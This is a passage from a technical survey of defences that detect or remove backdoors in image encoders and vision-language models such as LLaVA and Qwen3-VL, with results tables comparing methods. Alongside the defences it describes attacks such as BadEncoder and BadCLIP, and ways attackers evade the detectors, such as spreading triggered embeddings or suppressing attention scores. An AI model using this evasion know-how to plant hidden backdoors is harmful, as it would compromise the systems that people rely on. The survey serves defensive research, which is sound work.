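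T-Core has the best results on self-supervised encoders. Zhang and colleagues compared it with distillation, giving both methods the same 20% of a clean labelled dataset. Each cell in the table shows accuracy, then attack success. CorruptEncoder is another attack that poisons the training images, and GTSRB is a dataset of traffic signs.

| Attack, test dataset | No defence | T-Core, channels removed | T-Core, channels retrained | Distillation |
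|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted square, ImageNet-10 | 82.9% / 36.5% | 65.9% / 2.9% | 85.8% / 2.7% | 70.5% / 3.1% |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 75.3% / 44.9% | 50.8% / 2.5% | 62.4% / 0.7% | 62.4% / 1.7% |
| CorruptEncoder, ImageNet-10 | 82.4% / 58.5% | 63.6% / 2.6% | 84.5% / 0.4% | 69.6% / 4.7% |
| BadEncoder, GTSRB | 80.8% / 99.6% | 63.7% / 1.1% | 90.1% / 0.4% | 69.3% / 1.6% |

Removing the untrusted channels nearly eliminated the backdoor in every case. For the pasted square, the remaining 2.9% is about what ordinary mistakes would produce. A ten-class classifier that is wrong 34% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, would put 3.8% of images in the target class.

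But removing a tenth of the channels lowered accuracy by 17 to 25 points in these four cases, so those channels were clearly in use. Distillation was more accurate than masking alone in all four. T-Core's advantage comes from retraining the removed channels on the user's labelled images. The comparison with the undefended encoder is slightly unfair, because that encoder stayed frozen and might also have improved with some retraining. With CTRL, accuracy stayed 13 points below the undefended encoder's.

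Accuracy was lower when Zhang and colleagues ran the complete framework, in which T-Core isn't given labelled images that are known to be clean and has to select them itself. It was 72.4% for the pasted square, with 0.4% attack success, and 56.7% for CTRL, with 3.1% attack success. The whole procedure took about 18 minutes for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, of which the channel filter took less than two.

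### Restoring channels instead of deleting them

Setting a channel to zero also removes any useful function it had. A user who has an older, clean version of the network can instead copy the old weights back in. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. These models have an image encoder, a language model, and a small projector that translates between them. In the paper's experiments, the attacker fine-tunes only the projector.

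The PSR method scores channels using 256 clean examples. It looks for small changes in the channels' outputs that increase the model's error as much as possible, and learns mask values that keep the error low despite those changes. The channels with the lowest mask values are the most fragile. PSR restores these channels to their pretrained weights and keeps the rest of the fine-tuned projector. The recommended setting restores 30% of the channels in each layer.

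They also restored the same number of channels chosen at random, by low activation as in Fine-Pruning, or by large weights as in CLP. The table shows attack success, averaged over six attacks from their published results:

| Model and task | No defence | Random channels | Fine-Pruning's rule | CLP's rule | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, captions | 96.1% | 12.9% | 14.3% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
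| LLaVA-1.5, questions | 98.6% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | 94.5% | 41.0% | 38.7% | 26.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | 93.6% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 13.4% | 0.2% |

Surprisingly, restoring randomly chosen channels removed more than half of the attack's success in every row, and well over half in three. Without this random baseline, a test of a pruning method can make its scoring rule look better than it is. PSR was the only method that worked reliably. Fine-Pruning's rule did worse than random selection on LLaVA-1.5, even though the version tested also retrained the remaining channels on clean data, and CLP's rule did worse than random selection in one of the four settings.

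Copying back the old weights also preserved more quality than zeroing the same channels. When the trigger was a pasted patch, Qwen3-VL's captions scored 128.4 for agreement with human-written captions before either change, 124.4 after restoration and 107.9 after zeroing. The backdoor was in more than one part of the projector. Restoring only the first group of layers left attack success above 82%, and restoring only the second left it between 31% and 67%.

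PSR doesn't work on an encoder that learned a backdoor from poisoned images in its original training, because no earlier clean version exists. If an attacker has tampered with a well-known public encoder, the user could download the clean original instead. PSR is useful mainly when someone has fine-tuned a clean model on suspect data and wants to keep what the model learned. It also needs clean examples with correct captions or answers.

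### Estimating the change without the trigger

The scoring rules fail when they pick channels that don't match the trigger-activated change, so a better estimate of the change itself would help. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate it in the last layer before the classification, where the effects of all the earlier layers add up. They assume that the trigger changes this layer only as much as it needs to. For each class k, they therefore look for the smallest shift s that would make the classifier assign every clean image to k:

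$$\min_{s}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot(z_i+s)\ \ge\ 0\ \ \text{for every image } i \text{ and every class } j\neq k$$

Here z_i is the representation of image i, and w_k holds the classifier's weights for class k. Suppose there are two classes, and three images score 2 points lower, 1 point lower and 3 points higher for class k than for the other class. To bring all three images into class k, the shift has to raise their scores for class k by at least 2 points relative to the other class.

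If one class needs an unusually small shift, Iwahana and colleagues treat that class as the attacker's target. They then fine-tune the network to classify clean images correctly even with that shift added. In a backdoored ResNet-18, the estimated shift closely matched the true trigger-activated change.

The method needs a classifier and a small set of clean images. Someone who has fitted a linear probe to a self-supervised encoder has both, but the test for the target class may not work on the probe. Iwahana and colleagues argue that the shift is small because training on poisoned images moves the target's boundary towards the clean images. Training a linear probe on clean images, which lack the trigger, would not move its boundaries in this way.

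### Directions instead of channels

In a vision transformer, the channel may be the wrong unit to mask. Each block adds its results to the same list of numbers for each token, and the network can represent a feature as a combination of many of these numbers. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods that search for individual backdoor neurons, or score convolutional channels as CLP does, therefore don't transfer well. T-Core can treat each row of weights in a transformer as a channel, and it reduced BadEncoder's success rate from 98.8% to 0.3% on one transformer, while accuracy fell by four points. But it still has to keep or discard each row as a whole.

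Karayalçin and colleagues look for a direction instead. They take the average difference between the activations of images with the trigger and the same images without it:

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(F(x\oplus t)-F(x)\big)$$

This is close to the trigger-activated change, but it keeps the differences as a list of positive and negative numbers, so it records how the channels change together. After scaling r to length 1, they remove it from every weight matrix W that writes to the shared list:

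$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r\,r^{\top} W$$

Suppose the trigger raises two channels equally, and the network uses their difference to tell cats from dogs. Zeroing both channels would destroy the backdoor and the useful feature. Removing only the trigger's direction subtracts the two channels' average from each, so activations of 3 and 1 become 1 and −1, and the difference is still 2.

Across 33 backdoored transformers, this edit reduced average attack success from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 2.1% to 64.7%. The main exception was a trigger blended into the whole image on CIFAR-100. Adding the direction to the activations of clean images made the models classify 93.7% of them as the target class. These results are good evidence that a single direction largely controls the backdoor in these models.

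Karayalçin and colleagues do not present this as a defence, because they need the trigger to find the direction. They also studied only classifiers trained on falsely labelled images. A self-supervised encoder might represent its backdoor differently, especially if the trigger shares features with the target category.

However, a developer who has run PatchSearch or PoisonCAM may already have a usable copy of the trigger. They could paste it on ordinary training images, measure the direction, and edit the encoder, all in much less time than retraining would take. The measured direction would also include the effect of covering part of the image. Pasting ordinary patches of the same size and subtracting their average effect should remove most of that effect. Nobody seems to have tested this on a self-supervised encoder.

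## What can be checked when only the finished encoder is available?

Someone who downloads an encoder without its training images can examine the encoder once before using it, and can check every image they later feed into it. Checking every image takes more work, but a backdoor does no harm until the encoder receives an image containing the trigger.

Many of the tests below use BadEncoder, in which the attacker fine-tunes a finished encoder until every image with the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as one chosen picture. DRUPE also does this, and makes the embeddings of triggered images harder to tell apart from those of clean images. BadCLIP attacks CLIP with an optimised patch. BadVision uses a faint pattern over the whole image to attack the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, a model that captions images and answers questions about them.

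The user could test the classifier they build on the encoder, but this usually won't help. Neural Cleanse, an older scanner for classifiers, looks for a class that an unusually small pattern can push other images into. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) ran it on three classifiers built on one backdoored encoder. The classifier whose classes included the attacker's target had an anomaly score of 2.18, above the alarm level of 2, while the other two scored 1.23 and 1.49. To detect the backdoor this way, a user would have to guess the target category and include it in the classifier.

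### Searching for the smallest pattern that makes embeddings alike

DECREE, a scanner by Feng and colleagues, works on the encoder directly. It relies on BadEncoder and similar attacks giving all triggered images nearly the same embedding. In a backdoored encoder, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

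DECREE searches for a pattern t and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. It makes the mask as small as possible while keeping the embeddings of the altered images nearly identical:

$$\min_{m,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{average}_{p,q}\,\cos\big(f(x'_p), f(x'_q)\big) > 0.99, \qquad x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$$

Any encoder gives the same output for all images if a pattern replaces the whole of each one. A clean encoder should need a large pattern for this, and a backdoored one only a small pattern. DECREE divides the size of the pattern's mask by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. An encoder backdoored with a white square covering 9.8% of the image scored 0.037, so it had evidently learned to respond to only part of the square.

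Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It detected 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged two of the 111 clean ones. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. DECREE needs unlabelled images, about 1,000 by default, but they can come from a different dataset than the encoder's training images.

However, DECREE missed both the pasted-square attack of Saha and colleagues and CTRL, which uses a faint repeating pattern. Both encoders scored about 0.23, well above the threshold. Feng and colleagues note that the pasted-square attack succeeded less than 10% of the time when they reproduced it, and that they designed DECREE for backdoors that succeed more than 99% of the time. But the attack succeeds only about a third of the time on average in the standard test, so DECREE would probably miss many working versions of it too. When an attacker only adds poisoned images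 to the training data, the triggered images don't all have to land in the same spot, only nearer to the target category than to any other.

An attacker who controls the training can also spread the triggered images out on purpose. Feng and colleagues added a term to the attack that rewards this, with a weight α:

| α | Attack success | DECREE score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 0.056 | Yes |
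| 0.5 | 93.6% | 0.084 | Yes |
| 1 | 69.9% | 0.140 | No |
| 2 | 31.0% | 0.276 | No |

They conclude that an attacker must give up too much effectiveness to evade DECREE. That seems optimistic, since a backdoor that works 70% of the time is about twice as effective as the pasted square on an undefended ViT-B.

### Reconstructing a trigger for each cluster

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *SSL-Cleanse*, designed a scanner for the two poisoning attacks that DECREE misses. Like PatchSearch, it uses k-means clusters in place of classes. But it has no poisoned images to cut a trigger from, so it has to construct one by optimisation:

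1. The program runs unlabelled images through the encoder. In the main tests, the sample was a tenth the size of the training set.
2. It estimates how many clusters the embeddings form and runs k-means with that number.
3. For each cluster, it looks for the smallest pattern that gives images from other clusters an embedding like those in this one.
4. It flags the encoder if one cluster needs a much smaller pattern than the rest.

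For the second step, the program tries several numbers of clusters and measures how well each separates the images. If a is an image's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b). The program plots the average score against the number of clusters and picks the point where the curve bends most. On ImageNet-100, noise in the curve led it to pick 20 clusters. When Zheng and colleagues averaged neighbouring scores, the program picked 100, and detection accuracy rose sharply to 80%. The scan therefore depends heavily on an estimate that users can't check, because they don't know the true number of categories.

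In the third step, the program takes an image x_i from cluster i and an image x_j from another cluster, and adjusts the pattern t_i to minimise

$$L_i = -\cos\big(f(x_i),\, f(x_j\oplus t_i)\big) + \lambda\,\text{size}(t_i)$$

It does this twice per cluster, with a different measure of size each time. One run uses area, which suits a pasted square. The other uses the total strength of the pattern, which suits CTRL, whose trigger is large but faint.

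The last step uses an anomaly index based on medians:

$$\text{index}_i = \frac{|\,\text{size}_i - \text{median}\,|}{1.4826 \times \text{median distance from the median}}$$

Suppose five clusters need patterns of 100, 110, 90, 105 and 20 pixels. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 0, 10, 10, 5 and 80, with a median of 10. The last cluster has an index of 80 / 14.8, or 5.4, which is above the limit of 2, so the program flags the encoder and reports that cluster as the likely target.

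Zheng and colleagues trained 1,200 ResNet-18 encoders, half of them backdoored, and SSL-Cleanse classified 81.3% correctly. On ImageNet-100, it detected 108 of 150 encoders with the pasted square and 131 of 150 with CTRL. It also flagged about 15% of the clean encoders. If one in 100 published encoders contained a pasted-square backdoor, only about one in 21 flagged encoders would be backdoored, so a flag would justify little more than a closer look. Each scan took about 20 minutes on two graphics cards. The user can then train the encoder to ignore the reconstructed triggers, which reduced attack success to below 2%.

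### Covering part of an image and watching for a jump

PoisonCAM's masks rely on the fact that covering the trigger changes the embedding abruptly, and the same principle can be used to check single images. *TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) does this without extra images or any access to the encoder beyond the embeddings it returns, so it also works on encoders offered only as an online service.

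TrojanDec slides a square mask across the image and compares the embedding of each masked copy with that of the original. It fills the mask with fresh random noise each time, so an attacker can't design a trigger that looks like the mask. The similarities form one group if the image is clean and two if it contains a trigger. In an example from Liu and colleagues, most masked copies had a similarity above 0.9, but copies with at least a quarter of the trigger hidden were usually below 0.7.

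The program uses the gap statistic to decide between one group and two. It runs k-means on the similarities with K = 1 and K = 2, and measures the spread W_K within the groups. It then does the same for B sets of evenly scattered random numbers, whose spread is W*:

$$G(K) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log W^*_{K,b} \;-\; \log W_K$$

A large value of G means the real similarities are more tightly grouped than random numbers would be. The program treats the image as clean if G(1) is at least G(2) minus a small margin for chance. Otherwise, it picks the masked copy least similar to the original, because that mask probably covers the trigger. A diffusion model (a generative model that builds images by removing noise) then fills in the masked area.

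The main tests used BadEncoder, 32×32 images, a 10-pixel trigger and a 15-pixel mask. Across six pairs of training and test datasets, TrojanDec missed at most 1.1% of triggered images and wrongly flagged at most 1.0% of clean ones. In one of these settings, restoration reduced attack success from 100% to 1.4%, while accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 73.2%. Liu and colleagues report that the method also works against the pasted-square poisoning attack. When they placed the trigger randomly in each test image, detection stayed good, but restoration sometimes failed. On satellite images, 21% of attacks still succeeded after restoration, compared with 1.1% with a fixed trigger position.

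For two public encoders that take 224-pixel images, one of them CLIP, Liu and colleagues used a 150-pixel mask and moved it ten pixels at a time. TrojanDec missed at most 1.2% of triggered images and flagged at most 3.2% of clean ones. But a mask this large can miss a trigger near the centre. If the mask stays inside the picture, it can start only between pixel 0 and pixel 70 in each direction, so every position covers the same central area of 80×80 pixels. A trigger there would be hidden in every copy, so all the similarities would be low and the image would pass as clean. This case is realistic, because BadCLIP places its 32-pixel trigger in the centre. A smaller mask would avoid the problem, and Liu and colleagues already recommend small masks.

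Like PoisonCAM, TrojanDec assumes a compact trigger. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this assumption by masking more and more of the image. It divides the image into a 16×16 grid, covers the 256 squares one at a time in random order, and records the embedding after each step. It uses only the first three quarters of the sequence, because even a clean image's embedding changes abruptly once little of the image is left.

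The embedding of a clean image should drift gradually as masks cover more of the image. If the image contains a trigger, the embedding should hardly move at first, because the trigger almost entirely determines it. Once the masks have damaged the trigger enough, the embedding should jump to a position determined by the remaining content. This can also happen when the trigger is a pattern spread across the whole image, since the pattern survives the first few masks but not all of them.

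To find the jump, BackdoorIDS uses DBSCAN, a clustering method that links points within a given radius of each other and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. The radius depends on how much the first five embeddings differ from each other:

$$\text{radius} = s \times \text{average cosine distance among the first five embeddings}$$

Suppose s is 5. If the first five embeddings of a triggered image are 0.001 apart on average, the radius is 0.005, and a later jump of 0.3 splits the sequence into two clusters. If the first five embeddings of a clean image are 0.01 apart on average, the radius is 0.05, and embeddings that drift steadily in small steps stay in one cluster. The program flags any image whose sequence doesn't form a single cluster.

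Huang and colleagues added triggers to 5% of the test images. The accuracy figures below count every flagged clean image as an error:

| Attack | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 99.5% → 4.5% | 79.1% → 65.7% |
| DRUPE | 82.8% | 19.2% | 83.1% → 7.6% | 75.0% → 56.0% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 99.6% → 6.9% | 57.5% → 42.5% |
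| BadCLIP, ViT-B | 95.8% | 25.8% | 100.0% → 4.1% | 61.4% → 46.9% |
| BadVision | 97.0% | 23.8% | 99.0% → 3.0% | not applicable (captions) |

The missed DRUPE images matter less than they seem, because the trigger worked on only 49% of them, compared with 90% of those the detector caught. The false alarms are a bigger problem. With BadCLIP on the ViT-B, only about one in six flagged images carried a trigger, even though triggers were far more common than they would be in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues found that basing the radius on more than five embeddings brought false alarms close to zero while keeping detection well above that of earlier methods, so their default setting may be a poor choice.

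For small images and patch triggers, TrojanDec looks much better than BackdoorIDS, with about 1% false alarms against the BadEncoder attack compared with 17%. But the two papers used different encoders and datasets, and neither compares the detectors directly.

### Comparing attention heads

A user who can see inside a vision transformer can examine its attention without masking anything. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns weights that set how much information it takes from each token. *DetectViT*, by the same team (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), looks at the extra token from which many transformers take the embedding, and compares how the heads distribute that token's attention over the image.

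On a clean image, different heads concentrate on different places, and to a roughly similar degree. A visible patch draws nearly all the heads to itself, so they overlap unusually strongly. A faint whole-image pattern affects the heads unevenly, so some spread their attention widely while others focus on a few tokens. DetectViT has one score for each effect:

$$S_{\text{overlap}} = \max_{\ell}\ \text{average}_{h<h'}\cos\big(a^{\ell,h}, a^{\ell,h'}\big), \qquad S_{\text{spread}} = \max_{\ell}\ \text{variance}_h\Big(-\sum_i a_i^{\ell,h}\log a_i^{\ell,h}\Big)$$

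Here a^{ℓ,h} lists the attention weights of head h in layer ℓ, scaled to add up to 1. The sum in the second score is the entropy, which measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For an image of 49 tokens, the entropy is 3.9 if the head weights all of them equally and 0 if the head attends to only one. The user computes both scores for 64 to 128 clean images from any source and sets each threshold at that score's mean plus three standard deviations. DetectViT flags an image if either score exceeds its threshold.

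Huang and colleagues compared it with their earlier detector. BadViT and TrojViT are patch attacks on supervised transformers, and the last three attacks put the trigger in the image's frequencies, use correctly labelled training images, or optimise a whole-image pattern. Each cell shows the share of triggered images caught, then the share of clean images flagged:

| Attack | BackdoorIDS | DetectViT |
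|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 80.8% / 9.7% | 100.0% / 1.6% |
| TrojViT | 5.0% / 10.8% | 90.8% / 5.9% |
| BadCLIP | 93.2% / 16.9% | 100.0% / 0.2% |
| BadVision | 96.0% / 16.0% | 96.0% / 3.0% |
| BadEncoder | 96.0% / 17.1% | 99.4% / 5.3% |
| DRUPE | 95.1% / 22.1% | 95.6% / 4.4% |
| Low-frequency trigger | 0.0% / 26.0% | 93.4% / 7.1% |
| Correctly labelled poison | 14.6% / 25.5% | 94.0% / 6.5% |
| Optimised whole-image pattern | 45.0% / 12.8% | 99.1% / 0.6% |

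DetectViT is clearly the better of the two on transformers, and it takes about 0.02 seconds per image because running the encoder already produces the attention weights. Both scores are necessary. The overlap score alone caught none of the BadVision images, while the spread score caught 96%.

The lowest false alarm rates depend on the clean images used to set the thresholds. In the BadCLIP test, DetectViT flagged 0.2% of clean images when the thresholds were set with photographs of plants and animals, and 8.5% when they were set with photographs of food. A user should therefore choose images that resemble the ones they expect to process.

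Huang and colleagues also trained backdoors to keep the two scores low. They conclude that this can't be done without destroying the attack, but their results for whole-image triggers are less reassuring. When they suppressed only the spread score of BadVision, DetectViT detected nothing and the attack still succeeded 35% of the time, about as often as the pasted square does on an undefended ViT-B. Suppressing both scores reduced success to 11%. Suppressing both scores of BadCLIP also defeated the detector, but attack success fell to 15%.

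The main comparisons for BackdoorIDS and DetectViT leave out the pasted-square poisoning attack. Most of the attacks they include create a very strong backdoor, with a trigger that dominates the embedding or the attention. A weaker backdoor might not produce as clear a jump or as strong an overlap between attention heads.

### Detectors that do not search for a region

Another group of methods checks whether an image's embedding matches what the image shows. If an encoder gives a photograph of a lorry the embedding of a Rottweiler, something is wrong, regardless of what the trigger looks like.

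*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trains a decoder to rebuild images from their embeddings. Because an embedding leaves out most visual detail, the decoder is also given a few small pieces of the original image, covering about 10% of it in training and 1% when checking images. The detector flags an image if the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction is more than 1.5 times the average training error. Training the decoder requires unlabelled images, but they can come from another dataset and can include poisoned images if these make up less than 1%.

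*DEFUSE* replaces this decoder with SDXL, a pretrained diffusion model, which Chen and colleagues fine-tune to generate an image from an embedding. They pass the generated image and the original through DINOv2, a public encoder they trust, and flag the original if the two embeddings have a low cosine similarity. They don't compare pixels because two pictures of the same kind of dog can differ in almost every pixel.

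DeDe did much worse in the new tests than its developers had reported. The table gives AUC for the original results and area under the precision-recall curve for the new ones. On both measures, a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5 when half of the images carry a trigger.

| Attack | DeDe, original | DeDe, re-run | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted square | not tested | 0.52 | 0.81 |
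| CTRL | 0.912 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| BadEncoder | 0.981 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 0.997 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| CLIP with false captions | 1.000 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BadCLIP | 0.925 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

Chen and colleagues attribute DeDe's poor results to their larger images, which are 224×224 pixels and harder to rebuild. Image size may explain the results on CTRL, BadEncoder and DRUPE, which Hou and colleagues tested on 32×32 images. But the original CLIP tests also used 224-pixel images, so something else must have contributed to the drop from 1.000 to 0.59. DeDe also did badly in the DetectViT experiments, where it detected 7% of the BadVision images.

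DeDe had an AUC of 0.00 on the low-frequency trigger, which means that the triggered images had lower reconstruction errors than the clean ones. It separated the two groups, but in the wrong direction. Huang and colleagues suggest that this trigger leaves the embeddings almost indistinguishable from clean ones, but that would give an AUC of about 0.5. Perhaps the trigger makes an image smoother and therefore easier to reconstruct.

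DEFUSE is the more reliable of the two, but it still makes many errors. On the pasted square, it caught 85% of the triggered images, and 19% of the images it flagged were clean. With equal numbers of clean and triggered images, it therefore flagged about one clean image in five. When only 1% of the images carried a trigger and DEFUSE could remove at most 10% of all images, it worked well only against the CLIP attack with false captions. An attacker can also add faint noise that makes the reconstruction resemble the original. This reduced the AUC to 0.78, but the defender raised it to 0.90 by adding random noise.

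The Platonic defence does without reconstruction. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, start from the observation that large encoders trained separately tend to agree on which images are similar. They train a small network to recognise whether an embedding z from the suspect encoder and embeddings r₁ to r_K from K trusted encoders belong to the same image. After the network has converted them all to a common format, its score is

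$$\text{agreement} = \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos(\tilde z, \tilde r_k) + \beta$$

where α and β are learned constants. Training uses matching sets of embeddings from clean images, and mismatched sets in which z comes from a different image. No triggered images are necessary. A low score on a new image suggests a backdoor, and a related network can move the suspect embedding back towards what the trusted encoders imply.

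Chen and colleagues report good results on more than ten attacks. They also prove that, for an ideal version of the network, the average gap between matched and mismatched sets is at least as large as the mutual information between the suspect and trusted embeddings. But the proof concerns embeddings of randomly chosen images, so it doesn't cover an attack that turns a Doberman into a Rottweiler, which produces a much smaller mismatch than one that turns a lorry into a Rottweiler.

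### What each check requires

| Method | What it checks | Images needed | Other models needed | Access to the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Encoder | About 1,000, unlabelled | None | Gradients |
| SSL-Cleanse | Encoder | Unlabelled, 5–10% of the training set's size | None | Gradients |
| TrojanDec | Each image | None | Diffusion model, for restoration only | Embeddings |
| BackdoorIDS | Each image | None | None | Embeddings |
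| DetectViT | Each image | 64–128, clean | None | Attention weights |
| DeDe | Each image | Unlabelled, up to 1% poisoned | A decoder trained for this encoder | Embeddings |
| DEFUSE | Each image | Large unlabelled collection | Diffusion model and trusted encoder | Embeddings |
| Platonic defence | Each image | Clean, unlabelled | One or more trusted encoders | Embeddings |

DetectViT also needs a transformer with the extra token that gathers information, which not all of them have.

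DEFUSE and the Platonic defence are useful mainly when the suspect encoder is hard to replace, for example because it was trained on medical images or because a larger system such as LLaVA was built around it. Otherwise, a user who already trusts DINOv2 could use it instead. For medical images, the user would also have to check that a general-purpose encoder represents them well enough for a disagreement between the two encoders to suggest poisoning.
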